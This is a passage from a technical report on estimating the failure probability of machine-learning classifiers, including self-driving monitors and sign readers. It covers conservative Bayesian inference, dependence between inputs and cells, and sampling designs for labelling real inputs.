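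Repeating the calculation matters because an inflated prior can go unnoticed. If the evidence justifies only 50% prior confidence in the claim but the assessor starts from 90%, 8,300 failure-free demands will appear to give 95% confidence, when the correct figure is 68% (own calculation).

### Using the same data twice

The prior must come from different evidence than the test results. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of those results, so it counts them twice if they have already shaped the prior.

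In the worked example, an assessor who starts at 50% confidence in the claim reaches 90% after about 24,400 failure-free demands and 95% after another 8,300. If the assessor uses the first 24,400 to justify 90% confidence and then enters 8,300 of those same demands as a new test, the calculation gives 95% without any new evidence (own calculation).

The cell-based method makes it easy to mistakenly use the same labelled images twice, first to label the cells and choose their size, and later as clean demands. Images from the classifier's training set are unsuitable as demands in any case, since the classifier has already learned their labels. The simplest safeguard is to set aside a random sample of operational inputs at the start and leave it untouched until the prior is fixed. If the developers retrain the classifier after seeing its mistakes on that sample, the next test needs a new sample.

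### What happens after one failure?

Even a good classifier will eventually make a mistake. Salako and Muhammad studied how much failure-free operation is needed afterwards to restore an assessor's confidence. Their example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a *false positive*) or by not intervening when necessary (a *false negative*), and the failure probability $\lambda$ covers both.

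Statistical estimates of rare failure assume that the inputs are independent draws from a stable operational profile, in fixed conditions such as dry city streets by day, and that every decision has a correct label. These labels can be hard to obtain. If a monitor makes a car brake, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so analysts must simulate it.

The assessor has prior confidence $a$ that $\lambda$ meets an engineering target. The assessor also assumes that the monitor is imperfect. Salako and Muhammad support this assumption with studies in which even the best pedestrian detectors kept making errors. The weaker form of the assumption sets a minimum only for $\lambda$ as a whole, and the stronger form sets a minimum for each type of failure.

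The four theorems give the lowest possible confidence for each combination of prior knowledge and data. As long as no failure occurs, they all require the same number of demands. The table shows what happens in the paper's example when one failure follows about 900 billion failure-free decisions. The example assumes a prior confidence of 90%, a target of about one in 10 billion and a minimum probability of $10^{-15}$ for each failure type.

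| Theorem | Does the log record the failure type? | Minimum applies to | Further clean decisions to return to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | $\lambda$ as a whole | About 10 billion |
| 2 | No | Each type | About 10 billion |
| 3 | Yes | $\lambda$ as a whole | No number is enough |
| 4 | Yes | Each type | About 10 trillion |

#### Why does knowing the type make recovery harder?

Suppose the failure was a false positive. Under Theorem 3, the assessor's beliefs allow for a monitor that meets the target and makes only false negatives. The worst-case prior assigns to that monitor all the probability that the claim is true. One false positive rules that monitor out and leaves only monitors that violate the claim, so confidence in the claim falls to zero and no later success can raise it.

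Theorem 4 avoids this by giving false positives a minimum probability. A monitor that meets the target is then extremely unlikely to produce a false positive, but it still can, so enough operation without failures can restore confidence after one occurs. If the failure type is left out, the worst-case prior cannot use the difference between false positives and false negatives.

The thousandfold gap between Theorem 4 and the first two theorems also depends on the paper's example. In that example, after 900 billion clean decisions, the assessor can support a claim less than 1% above the engineering target, so further clean decisions can barely distinguish a monitor that meets the target from one that just violates the claim. The gap is much smaller when the claim is well above the target. The next table returns to the earlier example, with a target of one in 100,000, a claim of one in 10,000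 and a failure after 8,300 clean demands (own calculation).

| Minimum probability of each failure type | Further clean demands, type unknown | Further clean demands, type known |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-15}$ | 245,500 | 281,400 |
| One in a million | 39,200 | 51,100 |

Knowing the type now adds only 15% to 30%. The failure itself has a much larger effect, since even the smallest figure in the table is almost five times the original 8,300. The chosen minimum also matters, because a single failure is more damaging when the assessor allows the classifier to be closer to perfect, as a nearly perfect classifier would hardly ever fail.

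Theorem 3's result comes from a prior that treats one kind of mistake as impossible, so it does not prove that a classifier becomes untrustworthy after one mistake. An assessor with evidence against that prior can exclude it by stating a minimum probability for each kind of mistake.

However, leaving out the failure types can overstate confidence, because the worst-case guarantee covers only the evidence that the assessor enters. If the log doesn't record the types, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

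A classifier with ten labels can make 90 kinds of mistake, since it can confuse each label with nine others. An assessor who records each kind separately needs a justified minimum for every one, or a single mistake could reduce the worst-case confidence to zero.

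## What must be independent, and what if it is not?

Three assumptions about independence are easy to confuse, but any one can fail while the others hold. The variance formula in the cell-based method assumes that the estimates for different cells are independent. The bounds for clean runs assume that successive inputs are independent. The Liverpool group sums up its method in a slogan that treats robustness and generalisation as separate factors.

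### Are the estimates for different cells independent?

Dong and colleagues assume that errors in the estimates are independent. A classifier can do much better in common cells than in rare ones without violating this assumption.

The errors in the weights cannot be independent, however, because the weights must add up to 1. Neighbouring cells also get their weights from nearly the same data, since the bandwidth of 0.2 is 50 times the width of a cell. If inputs are evenly spread, the correlation between the errors of two cells is above 0.999 when they are adjacent and about 0.55 when they are 0.2 apart (own calculation, ignoring the edges of the square).

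#### The estimate needs less than the margin does

The expected value of a product is the product of the expected values plus a covariance, so

$$E[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( E[Op_i]\,E[\lambda_i] + \mathrm{Cov}(Op_i, \lambda_i) \Big)$$

The formula contains only covariances between the weight and the failure probability of the same cell, so correlations between different cells do not affect the estimate of $\lambda$. Within a cell, the errors in the weight and the failure probability should be almost unrelated if the assessor measures the failure probability on fresh random points.

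The variance needs much more. If $X_i$ is the product for cell $i$, then

$$V[\lambda] = \sum_i V[X_i] + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)$$

The group drops the second sum, which has about 3.9 billion terms for 62,500 cells, so even tiny covariances can add up. If all $m$ products have the same standard deviation and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the true standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$ times the one the formula gives (own calculation).

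| Correlation between cells | Margin should be wider by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 25 |
| 1 | 250 |

The last row gives the worst case for any pattern of correlations. The standard deviation of a sum of $m$ terms is at most the sum of their standard deviations, which is at most $\sqrt{m}$ times the standard deviation the sum would have if the terms were independent.

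In the Siemens example, the 97.5% upper bound is 0.000008 above the estimate. This margin could be 250 times as wide only if all 62,500 cells contributed equally. It would then be 0.002, and the bound would rise from 0.0049 to 0.0069. However, cells without an observed mistake contribute nothing to the formula. If the failures lie in 750 cells with an average failure probability of 0.25, which would match the published unweighted average of 0.003, the margin is at most 27 times as wide, or about 0.0002 (own calculation).

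Either way, the bound stays far below the test error of 0.0180. Correlated errors make the published margin too narrow, but they can't explain that gap.

#### The group's defence, and two repairs

Zhao and colleagues admit that the assumption is hard to justify in practice. They make it largely to keep the mathematics manageable, and point out that other reliability models that partition the input space make the same assumption. They consider the result useful as a first approximation.

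The precedent is reassuring only for models with few groups. With four groups, correlation can at most double the margin. If an assessor counts logged requests in a few groups, assuming independence is slightly cautious, because the errors are negatively correlated. For the four-cell example and a log of 1,000 requests, uncertainty about the weights gives $\lambda$ a standard deviation of 0.00136, while the formula gives 0.00139 (own calculation). Assuming independence is dangerous when the assessor smooths over thousands of small cells.

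Zhao and colleagues expect that Bayesian estimators with *joint priors* could relax the assumption. A joint prior describes beliefs about all the unknown quantities together, including how they are related. The Dirichlet distribution is one such prior for the weights, but it allows only negative correlations between them. It therefore could not represent the strong positive correlation between neighbouring cells, which a suitable prior for the Siemens square would also have to include.

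Correlation between the weights is easier to account for. The assessor already draws $B$ bootstrap samples and fits a density to each, so they can calculate the whole weighted sum once per sample and take the variance of the $B$ totals, rather than working out a variance for every cell. This variance includes every correlation between the weights, and the classifier doesn't have to run again. It still leaves out errors that many cells share for other reasons, such as those that occur when the classifier votes for the wrong label across a whole area.

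### Are successive inputs independent?

The bounds for clean runs assume that a classifier's results are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. Under that assumption, 30,000 clean demands would support a claimed failure probability of one in 10,000. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records that many frames in less than 17 minutes, but the frames are not independent. If the classifier reads a sign correctly in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, which looks almost the same.

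Failures also cluster, for several reasons that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* lists from earlier research. A sequence of inputs may enter a region where the software fails and stay there, or conditions may gradually become more difficult, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state, but this does not apply to a classifier that keeps no state between images.

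#### How much is a video frame worth?

Dependence changes how much information the sample contains. It doesn't change $\lambda$, and the share of misread frames still estimates $\lambda$ correctly on average.

Salako and Zhao use a model published by Jerome Klotz in 1973, which describes a sequence of results with two numbers. One is the failure probability $\lambda$. The other, here called $\kappa$, is the probability that the next input fails if the current one did. The correlation between successive results is

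$$\rho = \frac{\kappa - \lambda}{1 - \lambda}$$

If $\kappa = \lambda$, the results are independent. If failures are rare but tend to come together, $\rho$ is practically equal to $\kappa$. For estimating $\lambda$, $n$ results from such a sequence are worth about

$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. This is the *effective sample size*.

Clean runs follow a slightly different rule. Failures come in bursts with an average length of $1/(1-\kappa)$. If a burst lasts 10 frames on average, bursts start a tenth as often as single failures would, so a clean run of 30,000 frames is about as likely as a clean run of 3,000 independent inputs. The table applies both rules to 30,000 frames (own calculation).

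| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Average burst | Effective sample size for estimating $\lambda$ | Claim that a clean run supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as after a success | 1 frame | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 2 frames | 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | 10 frames | 1,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 frames | 150 | 1 in 100 |

A burst of 100 frames lasts just over three seconds, about as long as a car might take to pass a dirty sign.

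Inputs can also be related without following each other directly. Zhao mentions duplicate images, images from the same user or collection session, and neighbouring miles of road that share weather and traffic. For language models, Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent responses may contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. Suppose those responses come from 100 conversations of 20 responses each, and the results within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2. They then contain as much information as about 417 independent responses (own calculation: 2,000/(1 + 19 × 0.2)).

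Dependence can undermine a safety requirement as well as a test. In Pai's taxiing example, a network that misses each image independently with probability 10% fails to confirm a "No Entry" sign about 5 times in 100,000. But suppose that in one approach out of 100, glare hides the sign in all 12 images. The system then fails in at least 1% of approaches, 50 times the allowance of 2 in 10,000, even if the network still misses 10% of images overall (own calculation).

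#### Choosing a better unit

An assessor can often avoid most of this dependence by counting each approach to a sign as a single demand, or by picking frames at random from a long log. If the log covers 10,000 hours of driving, 30,000 random frames will be about 20 minutes apart on average, so few will show the same sign on the same approach. The frames may still share a season or a city if the whole log does.

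If clusters are unavoidable, the analysis has to account for them. For example, the assessor can bootstrap whole drives instead of single frames. Zhao recommends recording the order of observations, the boundaries between conversations, and which users or incidents they share, since nobody can correct for clusters that the log doesn't identify.

In their study of a self-driving car's safety monitor, Salako and Muhammad count each decision by the monitor as one demand, rather than each camera or sensor reading. They add that successive decisions may still be linked, so independence is at best an approximation.

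### How can clean results lower confidence?

An assessor seldom knows $\kappa$, but may have some doubt that the test results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* shows how to include that doubt in conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a probability $\phi$ that the results are positively correlated, but need not say how strongly.

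The worst-case prior then assigns all of $\phi$ to a system whose failure probability is just above the claimed limit $b$ and whose results are perfectly correlated. Such a system either passes every test or fails every test. If its failure probability is just above one in 10,000, it passes them all with probability about 0.9999, whether there are ten tests or ten million. Successes after the first test therefore provide no more evidence against the possibility that the system is of this kind.

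The later paper by Salako and Zhao gives the worst-case prior for an assessor who has confidence $a$ that $\lambda \le p_0$. If $\phi$ is at most $1-a$ and the assessor rules out negative correlation, the lowest confidence in the claim after $n$ clean demands is

$$\frac{a(1-p_0)^n}{a(1-p_0)^n + \phi(1-b) + (1-a-\phi)(1-b)^n}$$

With $\phi = 0$, this is the earlier formula for independent demands. The table uses the earlier example, with 90% prior confidence in a failure probability of one in 100,000 and a claim of one in 10,000 (own calculation).

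| Clean demands | Confidence with no doubt about independence | With 1% doubt | With 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 8,300 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| 30,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 81.8% | 47.3% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

With 1% doubt, confidence reaches 95% after about 10,100 clean demands, about a fifth more than without the doubt. It peaks at 98.1% after about 44,000 and falls back to 90% after about 230,000. With 5% doubt, it peaks at 92.9%. In this example, confidence cannot reach 95% if the doubt is above about 3.2%, however many clean demands the assessor collects.

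Confidence falls even after a million successes because the term $\phi(1-b)$ stays the same while the others shrink. The worst-case prior places all the assessor's confidence at exactly $p_0$, and a system that fails independently at that rate, once in 100,000 demands, has only about a 0.005% chance of completing a million without a failure. Perfect correlation therefore becomes the better explanation for the failure-free run. The real system may have a failure probability far below $p_0$, but the assessor's stated beliefs don't guarantee that.

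The fall also occurs with more detailed priors. The earlier paper examined three assessors who each had a complete, smooth prior for the failure probability and 5% doubt about positive correlation. Worst-case confidence rose and then fell for all three. It stayed close to the usual calculation longest for the assessor who began with the most confidence in the claim.

Salako and Zhao suggest that an unreliable system might pass every test because the tests are too easy or the oracle misses failures. An assessor who sees a very long run of tests without a failure should investigate both possibilities, because more tests of the same kind would not rule them out.

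Doubt about *negative* correlation has almost no effect when all the tests succeed. Negative correlation might occur if testers scatter very hard demands among easy ones, so that failures and successes alternate. This pattern becomes less plausible as the run without failures gets longer.

#### A small doubt can have a large effect

In one example from the later paper, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain of independence, the 99% upper bound on the system's failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt about independence, the bound is one in ten, about 2,100 times as high.

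The bound jumps because the doubt is now slightly too large to allow 99% confidence in a small failure probability. Raising $b$ then helps only by reducing $1-b$, the chance that the perfectly correlated system passes its first test. Even a 10% reduction requires raising $b$ to 0.1.

#### The Markov-chain analysis

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* applies the same kind of test to a classifier with two types of failure. It models the classifier's results as a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities for the next result depend only on whether the current one is a success, a false positive or a false negative.

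In the example, the claim is that the classifier fails at most once in 100 inputs, and the engineering target is one in 10,000. Each type of failure has a minimum probability of one in a billion. Salako and Muhammad vary the assessor's confidence that the inputs are independent. If the assessor is certain of independence, failure-free results steadily raise the worst-case confidence in the claim. If there is any doubt, the worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero. The calculations with and without doubt agree for longer when the assessor has less doubt about independence and more prior confidence in the target.

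Salako and Muhammad explain that a classifier with a high failure probability can still produce a long clean run if easy conditions persist. For example, a classifier that just meets the target and fails independently has about a 0.005% chance of producing 100,000 clean results in a row. A classifier that fails on just over 1% of inputs overall, but hardly ever switches from success to failure, has about a 99% chance. The clean run is therefore about 22,000 times as likely from the classifier that misses the target (own calculation for all three figures). A monitor that works all summer and fails whenever it snows would behave much like the second classifier, although a simple Markov chain cannot represent the seasons themselves.

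#### What would restore confidence?

The most useful evidence would be a limit on how long failures last. Suppose the assessor can show that $\kappa$ is at most $\kappa_{\max}$. The chance of a clean run from a system that violates the claim then shrinks roughly as $e^{-nb(1-\kappa_{\max})}$, while for a system with failure probability $p_0$ it shrinks as $e^{-np_0}$. Clean results will eventually raise confidence towards certainty if

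$$b\,(1-\kappa_{\max}) > p_0$$

In the example, $b$ is ten times $p_0$, so $\kappa_{\max}$ must be below 0.9, which means bursts of failures must last fewer than ten inputs on average (own calculation). Frames of different signs on different days are much more likely to satisfy that condition than consecutive video frames, which could easily violate it.

A few failures can also help, because a system that fails once and then succeeds can't have perfectly correlated results. Salako and Zhao illustrate this with self-driving cars and a claim of at most one fatal event in 100 million miles. If there are no failures, the worst-case confidence in the claim eventually falls to zero. After a few failures, it can approach certainty, but only after many more failure-free miles, and even more if some of the failures were consecutive. However, if the assessor's confidence in positive correlation is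 at least as high as the prior confidence in the engineering target, isolated failures leave the worst-case confidence permanently at zero.

The fall also stops if the system might have no faults, since a fault-free system would produce a clean run of any length. With confidence $a$ that there are no faults, the worst-case confidence rises towards $a/(a+\phi(1-b))$. For 70% confidence and 5% doubt about independence, the limit is 93.3% (own calculation). This exception might apply to a simple reactor protection system but would not apply to an image classifier.

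### Can robustness and generalisation be multiplied?

Zhao and colleagues close their 2021 paper with the equation "DL reliability = generalisability × robustness", meaning that an assessor should consider both how well a classifier handles a new input and how steady its answers are around that input. But Zhao warns against counting small input variations again if representative sampling has already captured them.

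The example of a sign reader shows when each applies (own calculation). Suppose it misreads 1% of signs in clean catalogue photographs. In use, blur, dirt and poor light make it misread 2% of the signs it reads correctly in the catalogue, and they never correct a mistake. Its failure probability in use is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%.

An assessor who tests only catalogue photographs measures a failure probability of 1% and must still account for the effect of blur and dirt, so it is right to multiply the success probability by 0.98. An assessor who tests a random sample of images from the vehicle's camera measures 2.98% on average, because those images already contain the blur and dirt. Multiplying by 0.98 again would give 4.92%, which is 65% too high.

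The same applies to language models, where a profile may record how often users ask a question but not how they phrase or format it. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of prompts, but not their meaning, altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older language model, by up to 76 percentage points. An assessor would need to know how often users choose each format to calculate a failure probability from such results, unless the test prompts are a random sample of what users typed and so already contain the formats in the right proportions.

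#### Does the cell-based method count variation twice?

The exact weighted sum doesn't, because it includes each possible input only once.

The image experiments are less clear. Dong and colleagues describe the autoencoder's reconstruction as a "clean" image, to which they add perturbations. This would avoid double counting if the reconstruction removed exactly the variation that the perturbations put back. But they based the size of the perturbations on the distance between classes, not on measurements of how images vary in use. For CIFAR-10, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 15 on the scale from 0 to 255 (own calculation), regardless of the camera's own noise. This problem is separate from the double weighting by density, which concerns how common each image is.

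Zhao and colleagues also describe their method as enlarging the test set with new cases around the original "seeds", and argue that the extra tests make the result more trustworthy. But variations of one seed are closely related. Suppose an assessor tests 1,000 variations of each of 250 seed images, and the classifier fails on half the variations of one image in ten and on none of the others. The 250,000 results estimate the failure probability only about as precisely as 530 independent results would (own calculation). More variations would make the estimate for each region more precise, but would not test the classifier on any new signs, roads or weather.

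#### When is the product of two averages correct?

Even for catalogue photographs, an assessor must be careful about which averages to multiply, because inputs that are hard to classify also tend to be sensitive to small changes. Suppose 90% of signs are easy and the classifier always reads them correctly. For the other 10%, it reads the clean photograph correctly half the time, and when it does, it also reads the blurred version correctly half the time.

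The true failure probability is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.5%. Average accuracy on clean photographs and average robustness over all signs are both 95%, so multiplying them gives a failure probability of 9.75%. This estimate is too high because multiplying the averages assumes that accuracy and robustness are unrelated. The product is exact if the assessor averages robustness only over correctly classified photographs. That average is 97.4%, and 0.95 × 0.974 gives the true success rate of 92.5% (own calculation).

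## When is it better to label a sample of real inputs?

The main alternative to using cells is to draw inputs at random from a log of real use and have people label them. The share of these inputs that the classifier gets wrong is a direct estimate of its failure probability $\lambda$.

Labeling a sample of real inputs avoids several assumptions that caused problems in earlier sections. Each label applies to only one input, so the classes don't have to be r-separated. The classifier's votes never replace the true labels, and the inputs contain real variation instead of uniform noise. The assessor doesn't need to fit a density either, because common inputs turn up more often in the sample.

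The log must still represent future use, and the labels must be correct. A second person can, with little effort, recheck the inputs where the label and the classifier disagree. This catches correct outputs that were counted as failures, but not mistakes the first person shared with the classifier.

The main drawback is the number of labels. Showing that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labelled inputs with no failures, and estimating the probability takes more labels than bounding it. Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, calculate that an estimate within 10% of the true value, with 95% confidence, requires about $400/\lambda$ samples. For a $\lambda$ of 1%, that is 40,000. Each label can also take far longer than five seconds. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting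 Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, give the example of medical scans where only a biopsy can show whether the classifier was right.

### Stratified sampling

One way to save labels is to sort the unlabelled inputs into groups, called *strata*, and label a random sample from each. The assessor then weights each group's failure rate by its share of the log, so the estimate stays unbiased even if some groups get extra labels. If group $h$ has share $W_h$, failure rate $p_h$ and $n_h$ labels, the variance is

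$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

For a fixed total number of labels, this variance is smallest when $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. In the four-cell example, cells A to D should get 28%, 23%, 20% and 29% of the labels, although cell D receives only 5% of inputs. A plain random sample would need almost three times as many labels for the same precision (own calculation).

The assessor doesn't know the failure rates in advance, so they have to group the inputs by something else. Li and colleagues used the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its chosen label. They split the inputs into the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the least confident 10%, and gave these groups 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels. For three classifiers of handwritten digits, this reduced the variance to between 20% and 38% of the variance under random sampling.

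They then trained three more classifiers on data in which the labels of two digits, such as 7 and 1, were swapped. These classifiers made mistakes with high confidence, and stratifying by confidence made the variance 2.9 to 3.8 times that of random sampling. The sampling design explains the size of this increase. If confidence is unrelated to mistakes, all three groups have the same failure rate, and the variance is $0.8^2/0.2 + 0.1^2/0.4 + 0.1^2/0.4 = 3.25$ times that of random sampling (own calculation). Sampling each group in proportion to its size would avoid the increase, but would save fewer labels when confidence does predict mistakes.

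The paper's preferred method selects a sample in which the neurons of the network's last hidden layer, just before the scores, have outputs distributed much as they are in the whole log. Across 20 experiments, the variance of the estimate was 38% to 71% of that from random sampling, so about half the labels were enough for the same precision. The saving was smallest for the most accurate classifier.

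### Sampling that looks for mistakes

When a classifier is good, a random sample of inputs contains few mistakes for developers to learn from. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) proposes DeepEST, which looks for mistakes and estimates accuracy at the same time. It picks the first input at random. After that, 80% of its choices favour inputs that seem likely to fail, based on low confidence or on neuron activity unlike that in training, and the other 20% are random. To correct for favouring likely failures, the accuracy estimate weights each mistake in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

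The group tested several versions of DeepEST on five image classifiers, with 200 labels per run and 30 runs each. The most accurate classifier made 95 mistakes on 10,000 digits. Random sampling found an average of 1.9 of them per run, and the confidence-based version of DeepEST found 44.6.

Finding more mistakes did not improve the estimate. The confidence version had a larger mean squared error than random sampling for all five classifiers, by factors of 1.2 to 7.2. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training data did better for three classifiers, by factors of 2.8 to 17, and somewhat worse for two. With only 30 runs, differences smaller than about a factor of two could be due to chance (own calculation).

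### Importance sampling and the missed region

DeepEST's correction is a form of *importance sampling*. The assessor draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours likely failures and multiplies each mistake by a weight:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} I(x_j)\,\frac{Op(x_j)}{q(x_j)}$$

On average this gives $\lambda$, because $q$ cancels out. The cancellation works only if $q$ is above zero for every input that can occur and fail.

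Suppose a sign reader has low confidence on 1% of the images in its log and misreads a tenth of those. It has high confidence on the rest and reads them all correctly, so $\lambda$ is 0.001 (own calculation). The assessor labels 1,000 images, most of them low-confidence.

| Group | Share of log | Images labelled | Weight of each mistake | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 1% | 900 | 0.01/0.9 = 0.0111 | 90 |
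| Confident | 99% | 100 | 0.99/0.1 = 9.9 | 0 |

The estimate is 90 × 0.0111/1,000 = 0.001, with a standard error of 0.0001. Random sampling would need about 99,000 labels to match it.

If the images also include the snow-covered signs from the earlier example, the true $\lambda$ is 0.002. These signs make up 0.1% of images, and the classifier always misreads them, here with high confidence. About 90% of the time, the 100 confident images include no snowy sign, and the assessor reports 0.001, half the true value, with a standard error of 0.0001 that makes the estimate seem very precise. Most of the remaining time, the sample includes one snowy sign, whose weight of 9.9 raises the estimate to about 0.011, more than five times the true value.

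The estimate is still right on average, but its real standard error is 0.0031, more than twice that of a random sample of 1,000. If the assessor had labelled only doubtful images, the estimate would stay at 0.001 however many labels they collected.

In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared eight sampling designs and found that one occasionally produced very inaccurate estimates. It did so whenever the sample included an input that the classifier had misclassified with high confidence.

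A common safeguard is to draw part of the sample from the ordinary operational profile. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture, with a parameter that sets how much to rely on the model that predicts failures. If half the draws come from the ordinary profile, no sampling weight can exceed 2. In the example, the standard error would be 0.00014 without the snowy signs and 0.0014 with them, which is about the same as for random sampling (own calculation).

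But the mixture still misses the snowy signs about 61% of the time. Ruling out an unknown failure region of that size still takes about 3,000 ordinary draws. Importance sampling therefore saves labels only on failures that someone can predict, while the unpredicted ones matter most for a claim of very rare failure.

### What later comparisons found

The 2024 comparison covered nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles, with 50 to 800 labels. Stratified random sampling was among the three most precise designs in 22 of 24 rankings. Plain random sampling made the top three in 12 rankings, and DeepEST and the method that Li and colleagues preferred never did. Most of the differences were small.

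*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) tested 13 sampling designs on 17 language models that classify computer code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Several established designs did no better than random sampling. The two best were stratified, with groups spread across the full range of predicted risk. The table compares one of them, KCenterHT, with random sampling at 200 labels. The results are medians across seven ways of predicting risk, and the last column is this report's own calculation.

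| Task | Typical error, random sampling | Typical error, KCenterHT | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate code | 0.025 | 0.021 | 29% |
| Finding technical debt | 0.034 | 0.028 | 32% |
| Finding vulnerabilities | 0.034 | 0.032 | 11% |

Larger savings are possible when the strata are based on accurate predictions of the model's performance. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) report up to a tenfold gain in efficiency from such strata on image data in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*.

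These results are not evidence about very rare failures, because the classifiers in the 2024 study were wrong on 5% to 43% of inputs and the code models on 1% to 58%. Estimates with an error of 0.02 are useful for comparing such models, but that error is 200 times a target failure probability of one in 10,000.

### Can labels and cell estimates work together?

The two approaches can be used together. Zhao and colleagues mention the 2019 and 2021 sampling methods and object that neither uses evidence about robustness. Cell estimates could supply that evidence in at least three ways.

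#### Cell estimates as strata

The assessor could group logged inputs by the estimated failure probability of their cells and label more inputs from the groups with high estimates. Wrong estimates would make the result less precise but not biased, as long as the assessor labels a random sample from every group. The assessor would also only need to examine cells that contain logged inputs.

For images, the computation may not be worthwhile. Dong and colleagues took longer to compute each CIFAR-10 region than the five seconds assumed here for a human label. The classifier already outputs confidence scores, so cell estimates would have to predict mistakes considerably better than those scores do to justify the extra work.

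#### Cell estimates as a control variate

A *control variate* is a cheap quantity that varies along with the one of interest and has a known average. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the same idea to combine a few true labels with many predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator, which in the notation used here is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \big(I(x) - \beta\,g(x)\big)$$

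Here $g(x)$ is the predicted failure probability of input $x$, such as the estimate for the cell containing $x$. The first sum is the average prediction over $N$ unlabelled inputs, and the second corrects it using $n$ labelled ones. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions.

If 1,000 labelled points in the Siemens example contain 18 mistakes but the cell estimates predicted 4.9, the corrected estimate with $\beta = 1$ is 0.0049 + (0.0180 − 0.0049) = 0.0180, so the correction removes the error in the cell estimates. For any fixed $\beta$, the estimator is unbiased even if the predictions are biased, and a suitable $\beta$ keeps the variance no larger than with labels alone.

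The saving depends on how well the predictions identify individual failures. Iyanda and Arief prove that for a yes-or-no predictor of rare events, the remaining share of the variance approaches

$$1 - \text{recall} \times \text{precision}$$

Recall is the share of failures that the predictor flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that fail. In simulations of overloaded power lines, a weak predictor reduced the variance by a quarter and a strong one by about 60%.

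In the sign example, before the snowy signs appear, flagging every doubtful image gives 100% recall and 10% precision. A control variate would then save only 10% of the labels, whereas importance sampling saved 99%. With the snowy signs, recall falls to 50% and the saving to 5%, but the estimate is never worse than one from random sampling (own calculation). Iyanda and Arief likewise distinguish a learned control variate, which is unbiased for any predictor, from a learned importance-sampling distribution, which must be shown to cover the failures.

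Cell estimates might reduce labeling only a little. In the earlier example of a classifier with a misplaced border, the cells with disagreeing outputs contain only a tenth of the failures, and half the inputs in those cells fail. Recall (10%) times precision (50%) is therefore 5% (own calculation).

No published study appears to have applied prediction-powered inference to cell-based reliability estimates. Two studies from 2026 come close:

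- *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) builds a control variate from a cheaper system's results in a small neighbourhood of each test scenario. Its purpose is to find failures, not to estimate $\lambda$.
- Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the probability that the next output will show a new kind of failure. An automated judge replaces some human labels, provided that every true failure has some chance of a human check. With a threshold of 0.1, this reduced the number of true labels from 3,045 to 896.

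*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of true labels needed, which reduce to the ordinary formulas if the predictions are uninformative. Voting in empty cells treats predicted labels as real observations, which the paper warns is invalid.

#### Labels as a test of the cell estimates

An assessor can also use a random labelled sample to check whether a cell-based estimate is *calibrated*, meaning that failures occur as often as it predicts. For the Siemens classifier, the cell-based estimate predicts about 5 mistakes in 1,000 points, and the test error predicts 18. If the assessor rejects the estimate after 10 or more mistakes, they would reject a correct estimate about 3% of the time and accept the estimate about 2% of the time if the true rate were 0.018. Labelling the 1,000 points would take about an hour and a half.

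For the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, 100 labels would be enough to distinguish between the cell-based estimate, which predicts about 32 mistakes, and the test error, which predicts about 9 (own calculation). Comparing predicted and actual mistakes separately for labelled and empty cells would also help locate the problem.

This check requires many labels when the estimated failure probability is low, and those low estimates matter most. Confirming an estimate of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 labeled inputs with no failures, and that sample would support the claim by itself, without dividing the input space into cells.

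### Comparing the approaches

In the table, $n$ is the number of labelled inputs and $m$ is the number drawn from the inputs that the assessor expects to be safe. The last column assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes on those $m$ inputs.

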